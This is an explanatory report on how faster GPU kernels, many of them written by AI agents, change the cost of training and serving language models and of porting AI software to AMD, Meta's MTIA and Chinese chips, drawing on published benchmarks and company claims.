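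Communication between chips can be the largest source of lost training time. A large mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts across chips, so each token travels to its experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer. In DeepSeek-V3, this exchange can take up to 60 percent of training time before tuning. Better communication kernels reduced it to between 30 and 40 percent on H100s. NVIDIA's engineers then ran the transfers for one batch while the chips were computing on another, which left less than 5 percent of the step waiting for the exchange. Code changes therefore recovered most of the lost time, but the communication kernels still occupied 20 of each H100's 132 SMs and made matrix multiplication about 20 percent less efficient.

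Overlap between computation and communication can also reduce the time a faster kernel saves. Suppose a chip spends 10 milliseconds computing while 8 milliseconds of communication run in the background. Faster kernels that cut the computation to 6 milliseconds would save only 2 milliseconds overall, because the chip would still have to wait for the communication to finish.

During Beam's training, one normalisation kernel occupied so many SMs that the communication kernels could not run alongside it. The developers replaced it with a faster cuDNN version that left enough SMs free, and each training step became 10 percent shorter. Measuring only the normalisation kernel's own running time could have missed most of that benefit.

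Chips also wait for one another when a model's layers are spread across them as a pipeline. At the start of a step, the later stages have nothing to do yet, and at the end the earlier stages have already finished. With *p* stages and *m* small batches per step, the idle fraction in a simple pipeline is

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

or 20 percent for four stages and 12 batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a typical loss of 15 to 25 percent for four stages. If faster kernels speed up every stage equally, the wait shrinks along with the computation, but its share of the step stays the same. Reducing that share requires more batches or a better schedule, and both are matters of software. The GB200's larger memory helped too, since it let NVIDIA's engineers halve the number of pipeline stages they had needed on the H100.

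### Failures and restarts

MFU doesn't include time lost to failures. Goodput measures this loss. It is the fraction of a run's total time spent on steps that end up in the finished model. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) combines the two measures:

chip time needed ∝ arithmetic in the model ÷ (MFU × goodput)

Beam's goodput was 77 percent and its average MFU was 18 percent, so the cluster delivered about 14 percent of its theoretical capacity over the 21.9 days. Because MFU and goodput multiply, failures don't reduce the percentage gain from a faster kernel. If each step takes 10 percent less time and failures are as frequent per hour as before, the whole run takes about 10 percent less time.

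The run recovered from interruptions 103 times. Training typically resumed after 9.7 minutes, but it took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. Beam's developers put the total time lost to a typical restart at about an hour. The run also lost any progress made since the last saved copy of the model.

The developers relaunched the run for the last fifth of the training steps with better hardware-fault detection, new alert thresholds and a different schedule for saving the model. Such changes can't prevent chips from failing, but they can help find faults sooner and reduce the work lost. Goodput rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent. Some of this rise may not be due to the changes, because the developers had also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. If all of that time fell before the relaunch, goodput for that period would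 have been about 81 percent with the time excluded, and the changes would have increased training progress per day by about 14 percent. Even that would be far more than the 1 percent that AlphaEvolve's kernel work saved on Gemini.

AI-written code can also recover similar losses outside kernels. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. The rule favours placements that don't leave a machine with spare memory but no free processors, or the reverse.

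### When training includes generating text

After pretraining, Beam's developers ran a reinforcement learning stage on about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks. For every chip that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated the model's attempts. A faster kernel for the backward pass would therefore have helped only about a sixth to a fifth of the chips, and would have shortened the stage only if the other chips were waiting for those updating the weights. The other chips ran the model, so their speed depended on the same kernels that determine the cost of serving it to users.

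## What faster kernels do for the cost of running models

Serving a model takes only the forward pass, with no gradients or optimiser step. A provider repeats that pass for every token of every answer, so a small improvement in a kernel can reduce a very large bill. How much it saves depends on which stage of serving uses the kernel.

### Prefill and decode

The model reads the whole prompt in one pass (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each new token (decode). Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows by one entry per token, and each decode step rereads all of it, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains.

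Prefill is usually compute-bound, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens is well above the H100's threshold of about 295. Decode for a single user processes one token per step, so it is memory-bound.

However, *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, reports that prefill becomes more sensitive to memory bandwidth when the prompt is very short or very long. Decode becomes more sensitive to arithmetic speed when the server handles many users at once.

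Decode takes most of the time when answers are long. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) timed a 27-billion-parameter model on a desktop workstation as it checked a manuscript against reporting guidelines. The model read 13,029 tokens in 16.9 seconds and wrote 19,219 in 580.6 seconds, or 1.3 milliseconds per token read and 30 per token written. Decode still took 59 percent of the time in a peer-review task where the same model read 78,983 tokens and wrote only 3,505.

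### The lower limit on decode time

A decode step has to read the model's weights and the KV cache from memory, which sets a floor:

time per step ≥ (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

A dense model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB, which just fits on an H100. Reading the weights for each new token takes 20.9 milliseconds at 3.35 TB per second, so one user can get at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token, about 140 billion operations, would take only 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's FP8 peak. Reading a 1,000-token prompt therefore takes at least 0.07 seconds on this chip, while writing a 1,000-token answer takes at least 21 seconds.

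Servers lower the cost by decoding for many users together, because one read of the weights then serves all of them. But each user has a separate KV cache, so decode attention stays memory-bound at any batch size (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Suppose the same model runs on four H100s, with 13.4 TB per second of combined bandwidth, and serves 64 users who each have 8,000 tokens of context. If the model has the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B and stores its cache in 8 bits, the caches total 84 GB, more than the weights. Ignoring communication between the chips, each decoding step takes at least 5.2 milliseconds to read the weights and 6.3 to read the caches. Each step produces 64 tokens, so the minimum is about 0.18 milliseconds of machine time per token, compared with 5.3 for a single user.

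A faster kernel can bring a server closer to this floor, and a smaller number format can lower the floor. In the example, halving the size of the caches would cut the step from 11.5 to 8.4 milliseconds.

The room for improvement varies between chips. *LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on compressing models for small devices, reports decode kernels that use 40 to 64 percent of the memory bandwidth on NVIDIA's Orin Nano Super, so each step takes about 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as it would at full bandwidth. On the weaker Nano, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so reading fewer bytes saves little time.

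Launch delays also slow decoding. If a model runs 800 kernels per decode step with a 5-microsecond delay between consecutive kernels, the delays add up to about 4 milliseconds per step, almost a fifth of the 20.9-millisecond minimum in the single-user example. Fusing kernels or recording the whole step as a CUDA graph can remove much of that delay.

For decode kernels, the share of memory bandwidth in use is a better measure of efficiency than MFU, the share of peak compute in use. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a workload on NVIDIA's H20 that performs about 11 operations per byte at a batch size of 64. Below 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed, so kernels that use 80 percent of the bandwidth reach an MFU of only 12 percent on this workload.

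### OpenAI's serving costs

In July 2026, OpenAI described how its model GPT-5.6 Sol had improved the software that serves OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) lists several kinds of change, but gives figures for only two:

| Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Rewritten kernels and a more efficient forward pass | End-to-end serving costs down 20% |
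| A better draft model for speculative decoding | Token-generation efficiency up more than 15% |
| Better balancing of requests across data centres, servers and chips | "Dramatically" lower costs, no figure |
| Settings tuned to each type of workload | No figure |

GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously rewrote production kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source GPU languages from OpenAI. OpenAI had trained the model specifically to write kernels in both. The model also found work in the forward pass that the server could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. OpenAI checked the new kernels with tools such as FpSan, an open-source program for validating floating-point code.

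Speculative decoding gets around the limit on decode time. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. If it accepts four, one read of its weights produces at least four tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model and monitored that model's training. A better draft model speeds up decoding without requiring faster kernels.

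The 20 percent figure excludes speculative decoding and load balancing but includes the changes to the forward pass, so it does not isolate the effect of kernels. A day later, OpenAI wrote in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the kernel work "helped reduce" the cost by 20 percent, within a "human-led process". The reduction from kernels alone could therefore be smaller.

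Still, minor kernels such as normalisations took at most 16.8 percent of inference time in the language models that Agarwal and colleagues profiled. If OpenAI's workload is similar, the saving is too large to have come from those kernels alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol must have improved matrix multiplication or attention, or removed work and idle time between kernels.

A 20 percent cut in cost means 25 percent more output for the same money. OpenAI hasn't published the old running times, the hardware or the mix of requests behind the figure, so outsiders cannot check it. In September, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) repeated both figures for a business audience without adding measurements.

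OpenAI's price changes don't show the size of the gain either. When it announced the savings, it cut prices by 80 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 percent for Terra, and left Sol's price unchanged. A 20 percent fall in serving costs could not by itself cover the cut to Luna's price.

### Mythos 5.1 and models used in biology

Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5.1 speed up seven open-source deep learning models that biologists use to analyse DNA and proteins. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives these speedups on an H100, relative to each model's original code:

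| Model | Parameters | Input | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromBPNet | 6 million | DNA | 1.6× |
| Flashzoi | 200 million | DNA | 1.8× |
| Enformer | 250 million | DNA | 1.4× |
| Profluent-E1 | 600 million | Protein | 1.6× |
| ProGen2 | 6.4 billion | Protein | 2.5× |
| Evo 2 | 7 billion | DNA | 1.6× |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | DNA | 1.4× |

The geometric mean speedup is 1.67×, and according to Anthropic the outputs are identical to the originals. Mythos 5.1 wrote custom kernels and also made the programs store intermediate results for reuse. A biologist might run a model thousands of times to test every possible mutation near every human gene, so reusing results may avoid a lot of repeated work. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the speedup came from the kernels alone.

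Anthropic estimates that the changes cut GPU costs for such analyses by 30 to 60 percent. That range follows from the speedups, so it is not independent evidence of a saving. A program that runs 1.4 times as fast needs 29 percent less GPU time, and one that runs 2.5 times as fast needs 60 percent less.

These gains are for whole models, so they don't shrink further when the rest of the program is counted. They are also much larger than the 20 percent that OpenAI reports for its kernels and forward pass.

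### Why less-tuned software gains more

Cost is probably the main reason academic labs' software had not already been optimised. Anthropic writes that this kind of optimisation would normally take a team of performance engineers weeks, which many academic labs can't afford. If a lab spends $20,000 a year on GPUs, a 1.67× speedup would save it $8,000 a year, less than the team would cost. A company that spends $1 billion a year on serving models saves $10 million from a 1 percent improvement, so it has already paid engineers to find most of the easy improvements. Mythos 5.1 did the work in days from the public source code, which makes optimisation worthwhile for software with far fewer users.

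The results of *LLM4LLM*, a system that optimises kernels inside a working model, show a similar pattern. Its baseline is eager PyTorch, and these are end-to-end speedups for some of the ten language models tested:

| Model | Speedup on A100 | Speedup on H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.79× | 1.92× |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.19× | 2.55× |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1.24× | 7.55× |
| Mamba2, 2.7B | 15.23× | 14.04× |
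| Mamba, 130M | 22.37× | 32.79× |

The first two are transformers, which PyTorch already runs fairly well. The others carry a compact state from token to token, which the eager code handles inefficiently. Before optimisation, a larger Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters took 959 milliseconds on the A100 and 1,446 on the newer H100, which suggests that much of the time went to overhead rather than arithmetic or memory access.

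The overall geometric mean speedups, 3.91× on the A100 and 6.98× on the H100, are high largely because these baselines are weak. For the four transformers alone, they are 2.17× and 2.53×. The generated attention kernels were competitive with FlashAttention for some combinations of prompt and answer length and slower for others. The system roughly matched or beat Mamba's own hand-written kernels in only some cases. A company that already uses expert kernels should therefore expect much smaller speedups than those in the table.

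Together AI launched a product in November 2026 that uses coding agents to rewrite kernels overnight, though an engineer has to approve every change before it goes into production. The company advertises up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X chip. Cross (2026) notes in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* that this figure comes from the company's own benchmarks, and nobody has published an independent test. It is also a maximum, so typical customers may gain far less. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) promotes a similar agent system that generates and validates kernels for inference. Both companies sell AI services, so neither account is a neutral measurement of what customers save.

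### What carries over from a test to a working model

A kernel can pass a benchmark and still make the model slower. *LLM4LLM* describes a convolution layer that an agent had optimised. The new kernel was much faster on its own but slowed down the complete model. In the isolated test, each run had to fetch its inputs from main memory. Inside the model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the cache and the original kernel was already fast.

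Some kernels also fail outright. A kernel may read slightly past the end of its input. This usually causes no error in a small test, because the neighbouring memory belongs to the same program, but in a full model the same read can hit a forbidden address and crash the server.

Prefill and decode cause a further problem because they call the same attention module with different inputs. Prefill passes many new tokens at once, while decode passes one new token and a full KV cache. A kernel written for prefill may not work in decode. If it doesn't, the program falls back on the old code and the answer arrives no faster.

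The system therefore starts from the user's own inference program. It measures how long each part takes, writes separate kernels for prefill and decode where needed, and puts each candidate into the model. It keeps a kernel only if the outputs are still correct and the whole program runs faster by a set margin. These checks are good evidence that the kernels still save time inside a full model on one GPU. The tests did not cover models split across several GPUs or servers that keep adding new users' requests to a running batch, both of which are standard in large services.

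### Kernels weighted by their share of production time

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* presents Atrex-Bench, a benchmark by Alibaba researchers that covers 30 operations and 440 input shapes. Its tasks and weights come from Alibaba's serving clusters, which have more than 10,000 accelerators and about 20 deployed models.

Five operations account for about 64 percent of the weight. The main attention operation has 36.1 percent, and a fused mixture-of-experts operation has 10.4 percent. RMSNorm accounts for 56 of the 440 shapes but only 2.5 percent of the weight. By Amdahl's law, making the attention operation 1.2 times as fast would save 6 percent of the total time for all the operations, while the same speedup for RMSNorm would save 0.4 percent.

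The researchers tested six models on an accelerator they don't name, using FlyDSL, a kernel language that hardly appears in training data. Each kernel's score was the shortest time the roofline model allows divided by the kernel's actual time.

| Model | Correct | Weighted share of the roofline | Speed relative to production kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 10.7% | 0.85× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 5.9% | 0.99× |
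| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 4.7% | 0.19× |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 4.3% | 0.33× |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 1.5% | 0.33× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 1.2% | 0.12× |

The last column is a median over operations and counts only correct kernels. The 10.7 percent figure isn't as bad as it sounds, because production kernels can also be far from the roofline. On one long attention input, the production kernel reached about 36 percent of the roofline. On a small decode task, it reached only about 0.3 percent, based on the published ratios, because launching the work took longer than doing it.

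The models were much better at memory-bound operations than at compute-bound ones. Claude Opus 4.7's median kernel reached 20.7 percent of the roofline on memory-bound operations and 0.9 percent on compute-bound ones. It matched production kernels on the typical operation but scored below GPT-5.5 overall because the most heavily weighted operations were mostly compute-bound.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max a profiler, a library of reference kernels and notes, and time to revise. On three operations, both models' kernels ran 1.06 to 1.31 times as fast as the production kernels. One of Qwen's kernels had started out about 29 times slower than production. But the researchers tested only one input shape per operation and timed each kernel in a single run. None of the three operations is among the ten with the most weight in the benchmark, so each accounts for at most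 2.5 percent of the benchmark's total weight. Even if Claude's speedups held for every shape, they would save at most about 1.5 percent of the time the benchmark covers.

The models in this study are several generations old. Newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra write much faster kernels, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The weights are more lasting evidence, because they show where a serving company would have to find its savings.

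### Generating samples for reinforcement learning

Cheaper generation also makes training cheaper, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write new answers after every update, mostly through decode.

*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of time that generation took in three production workloads at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports lower shares for its runs, which had shorter answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives figures for the main reinforcement learning stage of two models.

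| Workload | Source | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | Qin and colleagues | 87% |
| 30B mixture-of-experts model | *CantoneseLLM v2* | 87% |
| Moonlight | Qin and colleagues | 84% |
| 8B dense model | *CantoneseLLM v2* | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Qin and colleagues | 63% |
| Long reasoning | Gholipour and colleagues | 58% |
| Production-style requests | Gholipour and colleagues | 49% |

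Answer length explains much of the variation. In an earlier, cheaper stage of the CantoneseLLM project, generation took only 37 percent of the time for the smaller model and 23 percent for the larger one. The share rose as the models' reasoning grew longer.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *KV4-RL* how a decode improvement affects a whole training run. They stored most of the KV cache in 4 bits instead of 16 while an 8-billion-parameter model generated its samples. Over 400 iterations, generation became 1.80 times as fast and complete iterations 1.27 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, generation must have taken about 48 percent of the original time. If it had taken 87 percent, as it did for Kimi-K2, the same improvement would have made each iteration about 1.63 times as fast.

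They chose to compress the cache rather than the weights because their system starts a new answer whenever another finishes, which keeps the batch large. In one comparison, this raised the average amount of cached data in use at each step by a factor of 7.8. Each read of the weights also served many answers, so compressing the weights would have helped less.

Scheduling can matter as much as kernels. When a system waits for every answer before it updates the model, a few very long answers can leave most chips idle. Qin and colleagues found that waiting for these last answers could take nearly half of the generation time. Their system splits long answers into chunks, moves work between machines and uses speculative decoding. Together, these changes raised generation throughput by 44 to 104 percent.

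A faster kernel can also harm training, even if users would notice nothing wrong, by creating small numerical differences between the software that generates samples and the software that trains on them. Such differences made CUDA Agent's first run collapse. When Park and colleagues stored the whole cache in 4 bits, the trained model scored 5.24 percentage points lower on a mathematics test than one trained on 16-bit samples, despite a standard correction for these differences. Keeping the first few and most recent tokens in 8 bits brought the average score over six tests to within half a point of 16-bit training.

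## Moving AI software to new chips

A faster kernel gets more work out of chips that a company already uses. Kernels for an unfamiliar chip can let the company run its models on hardware it could not use before, which can add much more capacity. A company with 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs that makes its software 5 percent faster gains the equivalent of 5,000 chips. Getting 50,000 comparable AMD GPUs working would increase its capacity by up to half. The company still has to buy the AMD chips, so porting its software adds to the world's computing power only if those chips would otherwise have sat idle or never been made.

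Companies want this choice because computing power is scarce and hard to plan for. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that Anthropic has spending commitments of nearly $901 billion, mostly for computing power and chips. Amodei said the company has to judge its needs a year or two ahead, without knowing its future revenue. Using several kinds of chip gives Anthropic more sellers to choose from, though it still has to decide how much to buy.

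### Why missing kernels tied developers to NVIDIA

Code written for CUDA, NVIDIA's nearly 20-year-old programming platform, does not run directly on other companies' chips. AMD has tools that translate CUDA into HIP, its own equivalent, but the translated code can be slow. AMD's data-centre GPUs run threads in groups of 64, for example, so a kernel designed around NVIDIA's warps of 32 may leave part of an AMD chip idle.

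A missing kernel is worse than a slow one because it can keep a whole model off the chip. Meta's ad-ranking models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data, such as hashing the IDs of pages a user has visited. According to *KernelEvolve*, if an accelerator has no kernel for even one of these operations, Meta has to delay the launch or move the preparation to separate CPU servers. For one production model, the slowest 1 percent of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with the extra servers and 61 without them. The paper attributes 10 to 20 milliseconds of the delay to the additional network traffic.

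Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks per operation for each kind of chip. At that rate, one specialist would need 23 to 92 years to cover 200 operations on three kinds of chip, while a new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

### Anthropic's three-day port

In November 2026, shortly before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos Preview had ported or written almost all the kernels needed to run Claude on AMD's MI355X. The work took about three days, compared with an estimated 6 to 12 months using traditional engineering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* collects the versions that the company has given:

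| Where Anthropic said it | Who did the work | Time | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD event, July | One engineer and Claude | Left running "over the weekend" | Its leading model on a rack of MI355Xs |
| Investor video, November | Mythos, with "basically no human intervention" | Three days | Getting Claude running on AMD |
| Footnote in that video | Mythos Preview | About three days | Prefill for one model |
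| Prospectus, November | Engineering teams using Claude | No figure | New chip platforms in general |

Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, gave both spoken accounts. A weekend and three days are roughly compatible, but in July he described performance that was still climbing and gave no end point. The prospectus, the most formal of the four accounts, makes the most cautious claims about the time saved and the role of people.

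The footnote limits the claim to prefill for one Anthropic model "at a useful level of performance". Anthropic has not said whether decode also worked, or how the speed compared with NVIDIA's chips. The figure of 6 to 12 months comes from the company's experience with earlier accelerators, and it is unclear whether those projects stopped at the same point. Mythos probably also had an advantage over the earlier teams because it could port Anthropic's already working software for NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips.

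A first working version can be very slow, so "useful" could mean many things. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks the speed of open-source software on the same AMD chip. In SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, throughput rose from about 67 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU in 26 days, partly because developers switched from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* describes a single code change that raised the speed for each user from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens per second. The chip had not changed, so software had been the limit. Anthropic's port is good evidence that a model can now do most of the work of getting started on a new chip, but it provides little evidence of how close the result came to the chip's full speed.

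### KernelEvolve

Meta runs its models on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on its own accelerator, MTIA. Meta's KernelEvolve system searches a graph in which each node is a kernel and each edge is a revision. A kernel's score is its speedup over compiled PyTorch, or 0 if it fails to compile or gives wrong results. A greedy, tree-based or evolutionary rule picks which kernels to revise next. The search ends when the budget runs out, progress stalls or a kernel reaches the target score.

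KernelEvolve builds a new prompt at each step from the kernel's history, error messages, performance profile and relevant documentation, so the model can fix a bug and change the memory layout in the same revision. Some earlier systems used separate fixed prompts for repairing kernels and for speeding them up.

The documentation matters most for MTIA, which hardly appears in public training data. The chip includes a grid of small processors, and MTIA's version of Triton has commands for passing data between neighbouring processors, so that each doesn't have to fetch it from memory. Without the documentation, models wrote GPU code, which failed to compile on MTIA or gave wrong results.

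Meta tested KernelEvolve with 160 basic PyTorch operations on NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and its own MTIA v3. KernelEvolve produced a kernel that passed the correctness test in all 480 cases, but for two of the six operations whose searches the paper shows in detail, it never found a kernel faster than PyTorch.

The speedups were larger for a convolution that Meta uses to process sequences of user events. Meta compared the generated kernels with PyTorch's direct method and with a common workaround that treats the sequence as a two-dimensional image in order to use better-tuned library code.

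| Chip | Speedup over direct method | Speedup over workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

A caption in the paper gives the highest speedup as 6.22×, not 6.54×. On the H100, the direct method launches five kernels, three of which only rearrange data, while KernelEvolve's version needs two. The speedup is largest on MTIA, probably because Meta's library for its own chip was the least mature. The larger speedup doesn't mean that MTIA ran the convolution faster than the H100 did.

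These kernels are also tuned for a narrow range of inputs. The H100 kernel ran at 0.63 times the speed of the direct method on an input much larger than the one it was tuned for. Meta therefore keeps the library code as a fallback and chooses between the kernel and the library code based on the input's shape.

### What training on AMD chips takes besides kernels

Meta began running trained models on AMD GPUs in 2024. Training on them is harder because it also requires backward kernels and synchronized work across many chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta and AMD engineers moved the training of recommendation models to AMD's MI350X. Meta now uses tens of thousands of these chips.

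AI agents did part of the porting. They compiled translated CUDA code, fixed the errors until it built, and wrote substitutes for libraries that AMD lacked. They also tuned kernels using instructions based on what Meta's engineers had learned about the chip. The processors in AMD's MI350X are spread over eight pieces of silicon, which have to coordinate whenever many threads update the same number in memory. Kernels that do this constantly can run more than ten times slower than on NVIDIA's B200. In one attention kernel, an agent summed the updates in registers first and wrote each total to memory once. This cut the kernel's time from 32 to 14 milliseconds and made training the whole model 25 percent faster. These figures imply that the kernel had taken about 36 percent of the original training time. The agents succeeded on more than 80 percent of the dozens of kernels they tried.

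Much of the remaining work had little to do with compute kernels:

- AMD's communication library was half as fast as NVIDIA's. One reason was a message format that wrote 128 bytes at a time, although AMD's cache works in lines of 64. A new format and other changes brought the library within 10 to 15 percent of NVIDIA's.
- The MI350X has 288 GB of memory, compared with the B200's 180. Larger batches, less recomputation and moving lookup tables onto the GPU made one model 1.26 times as fast.
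- The engineers let the chips exceed their nominal power in short bursts, up to an average of 1.36 times that level over 50 milliseconds. This sped up training by 3 to 6 percent.
- Some chips occasionally computed wrong numbers without crashing. Meta now has all the GPUs in a server repeat the same calculation, and removes the server if one of them disagrees with the rest.

For the model that gained 1.26× from changes to memory use, kernel improvements added a further factor of about 1.19, bringing the total to 1.5× over the direct port.

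Across ten production models, AMD's MI350X trained at a geometric mean of 101.2 percent of the speed of Nvidia's B200, with equal numbers of GPUs and equal batch sizes. Results for individual models ranged from 82 to 130 percent. The model with the lowest result relied on TF32, which the MI350X has to emulate with three bf16 multiplications. Matrix multiplication generally took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X, but the chip made up the time mainly by running hand-written Triton kernels and table lookups faster.

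The comparison favours AMD in that Meta ran the B200 at 750 watts, below its usual limit of 1,000, so that air could cool it, while the MI350X ran at its full 1,000 watts. It also favours NVIDIA, because using equal batch sizes left much of the AMD chip's memory unused. Larger batches raised one model's speed on the MI350X from 94 to 110 percent of its speed on the B200. The two chips therefore perform about equally in Meta's data centres, after a great deal of engineering, and other buyers could see a different ratio.

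### Chinese chips and export controls

*KernelGenBench* gave AI systems the same 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms, including chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. Two vendors remain anonymous. The systems wrote every kernel in Triton and had 30 minutes for each operation. Two of them did as follows:

| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6, correct | Speed | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0, correct | Speed |
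|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 92% | 0.86× | 87% | 1.00× |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80× | 56% | 1.01× |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87× | 64% | 0.99× |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83× | 25% | 1.01× |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18× | 53% | 0.82× |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89× | 59% | 1.00× |

The speeds are relative to each platform's own PyTorch operations and count only correct kernels, so they can't be used to compare the chips. Claude Code wrote correct kernels almost everywhere, but on Platform A its kernels were more than five times slower than the existing ones. AutoKernel, a specialised agent, was much less accurate outside NVIDIA's platform.

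Some failures came from the vendors' software. Moore Threads' version of Triton rejects code that mixes 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and this error occurred in 288 recorded attempts. Iluvatar's compiler lacked features that at least ten of the operations needed, and it sometimes hung or crashed. Results also depended on the model. Within Claude Code, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-27B scored 80 percent on NVIDIA but 23 percent on Iluvatar, while MiniMax M-2.5, also Chinese, scored 69 percent on both.

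Claude Code with Opus 4.6 also needed more tokens and time on chips other than NVIDIA's. It used 84 million tokens and 9 hours for all 110 operations on NVIDIA, and up to 173 million tokens and 18 hours on the others. Even 18 hours is very little compared with weeks of expert work on each operation.

These results matter for US export controls, which restrict China's access to NVIDIA's most advanced chips. A Chinese developer who turns to domestic chips faces weaker hardware and less mature software. If AI agents can close the software gap in days or weeks, the controls will only hold back Chinese developers through the weaker hardware. For example, if poor kernels keep a company's domestic chips at 20 percent of their peak performance, raising that to 30 percent would add as much computing power as buying 50 percent more chips.

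Better kernels cannot make up for chips that a country cannot manufacture, and they cannot add memory bandwidth to the chips it has. The effect of the controls would therefore depend more on the number and quality of chips. How fast China is closing the software gap is also uncertain. *KernelGenBench* covers basic operations on single chips, and a large training run requires much more, as Meta's experience with AMD shows. Repeating Anthropic's port would also require a model about as capable as Mythos Preview.

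### How much of NVIDIA's software advantage is left?

AMD's managers say Nvidia's software advantage is disappearing. Anush Elangovan, who heads AMD's AI software, said in April 2026 that Claude was better than AMD's own translation tool because it could search the web. In July, his colleague Andrew Dieckman said that customers hardly ever brought up CUDA with him any more. A year earlier, AMD's kernel-writing agent, GEAK, still performed worse than experts.

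At the same July event, OpenAI's Philippe Tillet said that a single engineer needed only a few days to confirm that everything worked on AMD's new Helios racks, and that agents were taking over the jobs of kernel engineers. OpenAI is an AMD customer that stands to gain if AMD's share price rises. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, estimate that AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta rebates in stock that could slightly exceed the price of the chips, if the share price rises far enough and the two companies buy enough chips.

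NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued the opposite in an April interview. He said that NVIDIA also uses AI to write kernels, and that "nobody knows our architecture better than we do". He called Anthropic's use of other accelerators "a unique instance, not a trend", according to Tom's Hardware. Meta trains on AMD GPUs at large scale, which makes it hard to defend the claim that Anthropic is unique.

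The first claim is stronger, but it concerns the best possible speed on NVIDIA's chips, while AMD and OpenAI are describing the work needed to get started on another chip, so both can be right. AMD's slower matrix multiplications at Meta suggest that years of tuning still matter, and NVIDIA's AVO agent has improved on the company's attention library. But a buyer can accept a slower chip if it is cheap enough. Zhang and colleagues write that the B200 does more work per watt, but the MI350X's lower total cost determines what Meta buys.

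Shan and colleagues think agents may even give AMD an advantage, because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. An agent can read and change that code, which it can't do with a closed library such as Nvidia's cuBLAS.

### The shortage of chips to test on

An agent has to run a kernel on the actual chip to find out whether it is correct and fast. AMD's engineers complain most about a lack of stable GPU clusters for development, according to Shan and colleagues, and agents have made the shortage worse. An engineer working on software that spreads a model over many servers used to need a couple of machines, but can now direct dozens of agents, each of which may start more agents that also need GPUs. AMD planned to add about 8,000 GPUs for internal development during 2026, but its capacity would still be less than a tenth of NVIDIA's. In July, managers moved machines away from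 a team testing the serving framework vLLM, and the team's progress reversed.

A server at Meta can run hundreds of kernel-writing agents but holds only 8 GPUs or 24 MTIA chips. If each agent reserved a chip, it would occupy that chip for 8 to 12 minutes per attempt, mostly while the language model was still writing. KernelEvolve avoids this idle time by generating code on ordinary processors and sending only finished kernels to a shared remote pool of accelerators, though each test still needs a chip.

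The shortage is likely to be worst when a design is new, with few chips in existence and most kernels still missing. NVIDIA's Rubin uses nearly the same instructions as Blackwell, but AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to test its software on both. Anthropic expects its first new-generation chips in the first half of 2027, and many of the kernels Mythos produced for the MI355X will probably need rewriting.

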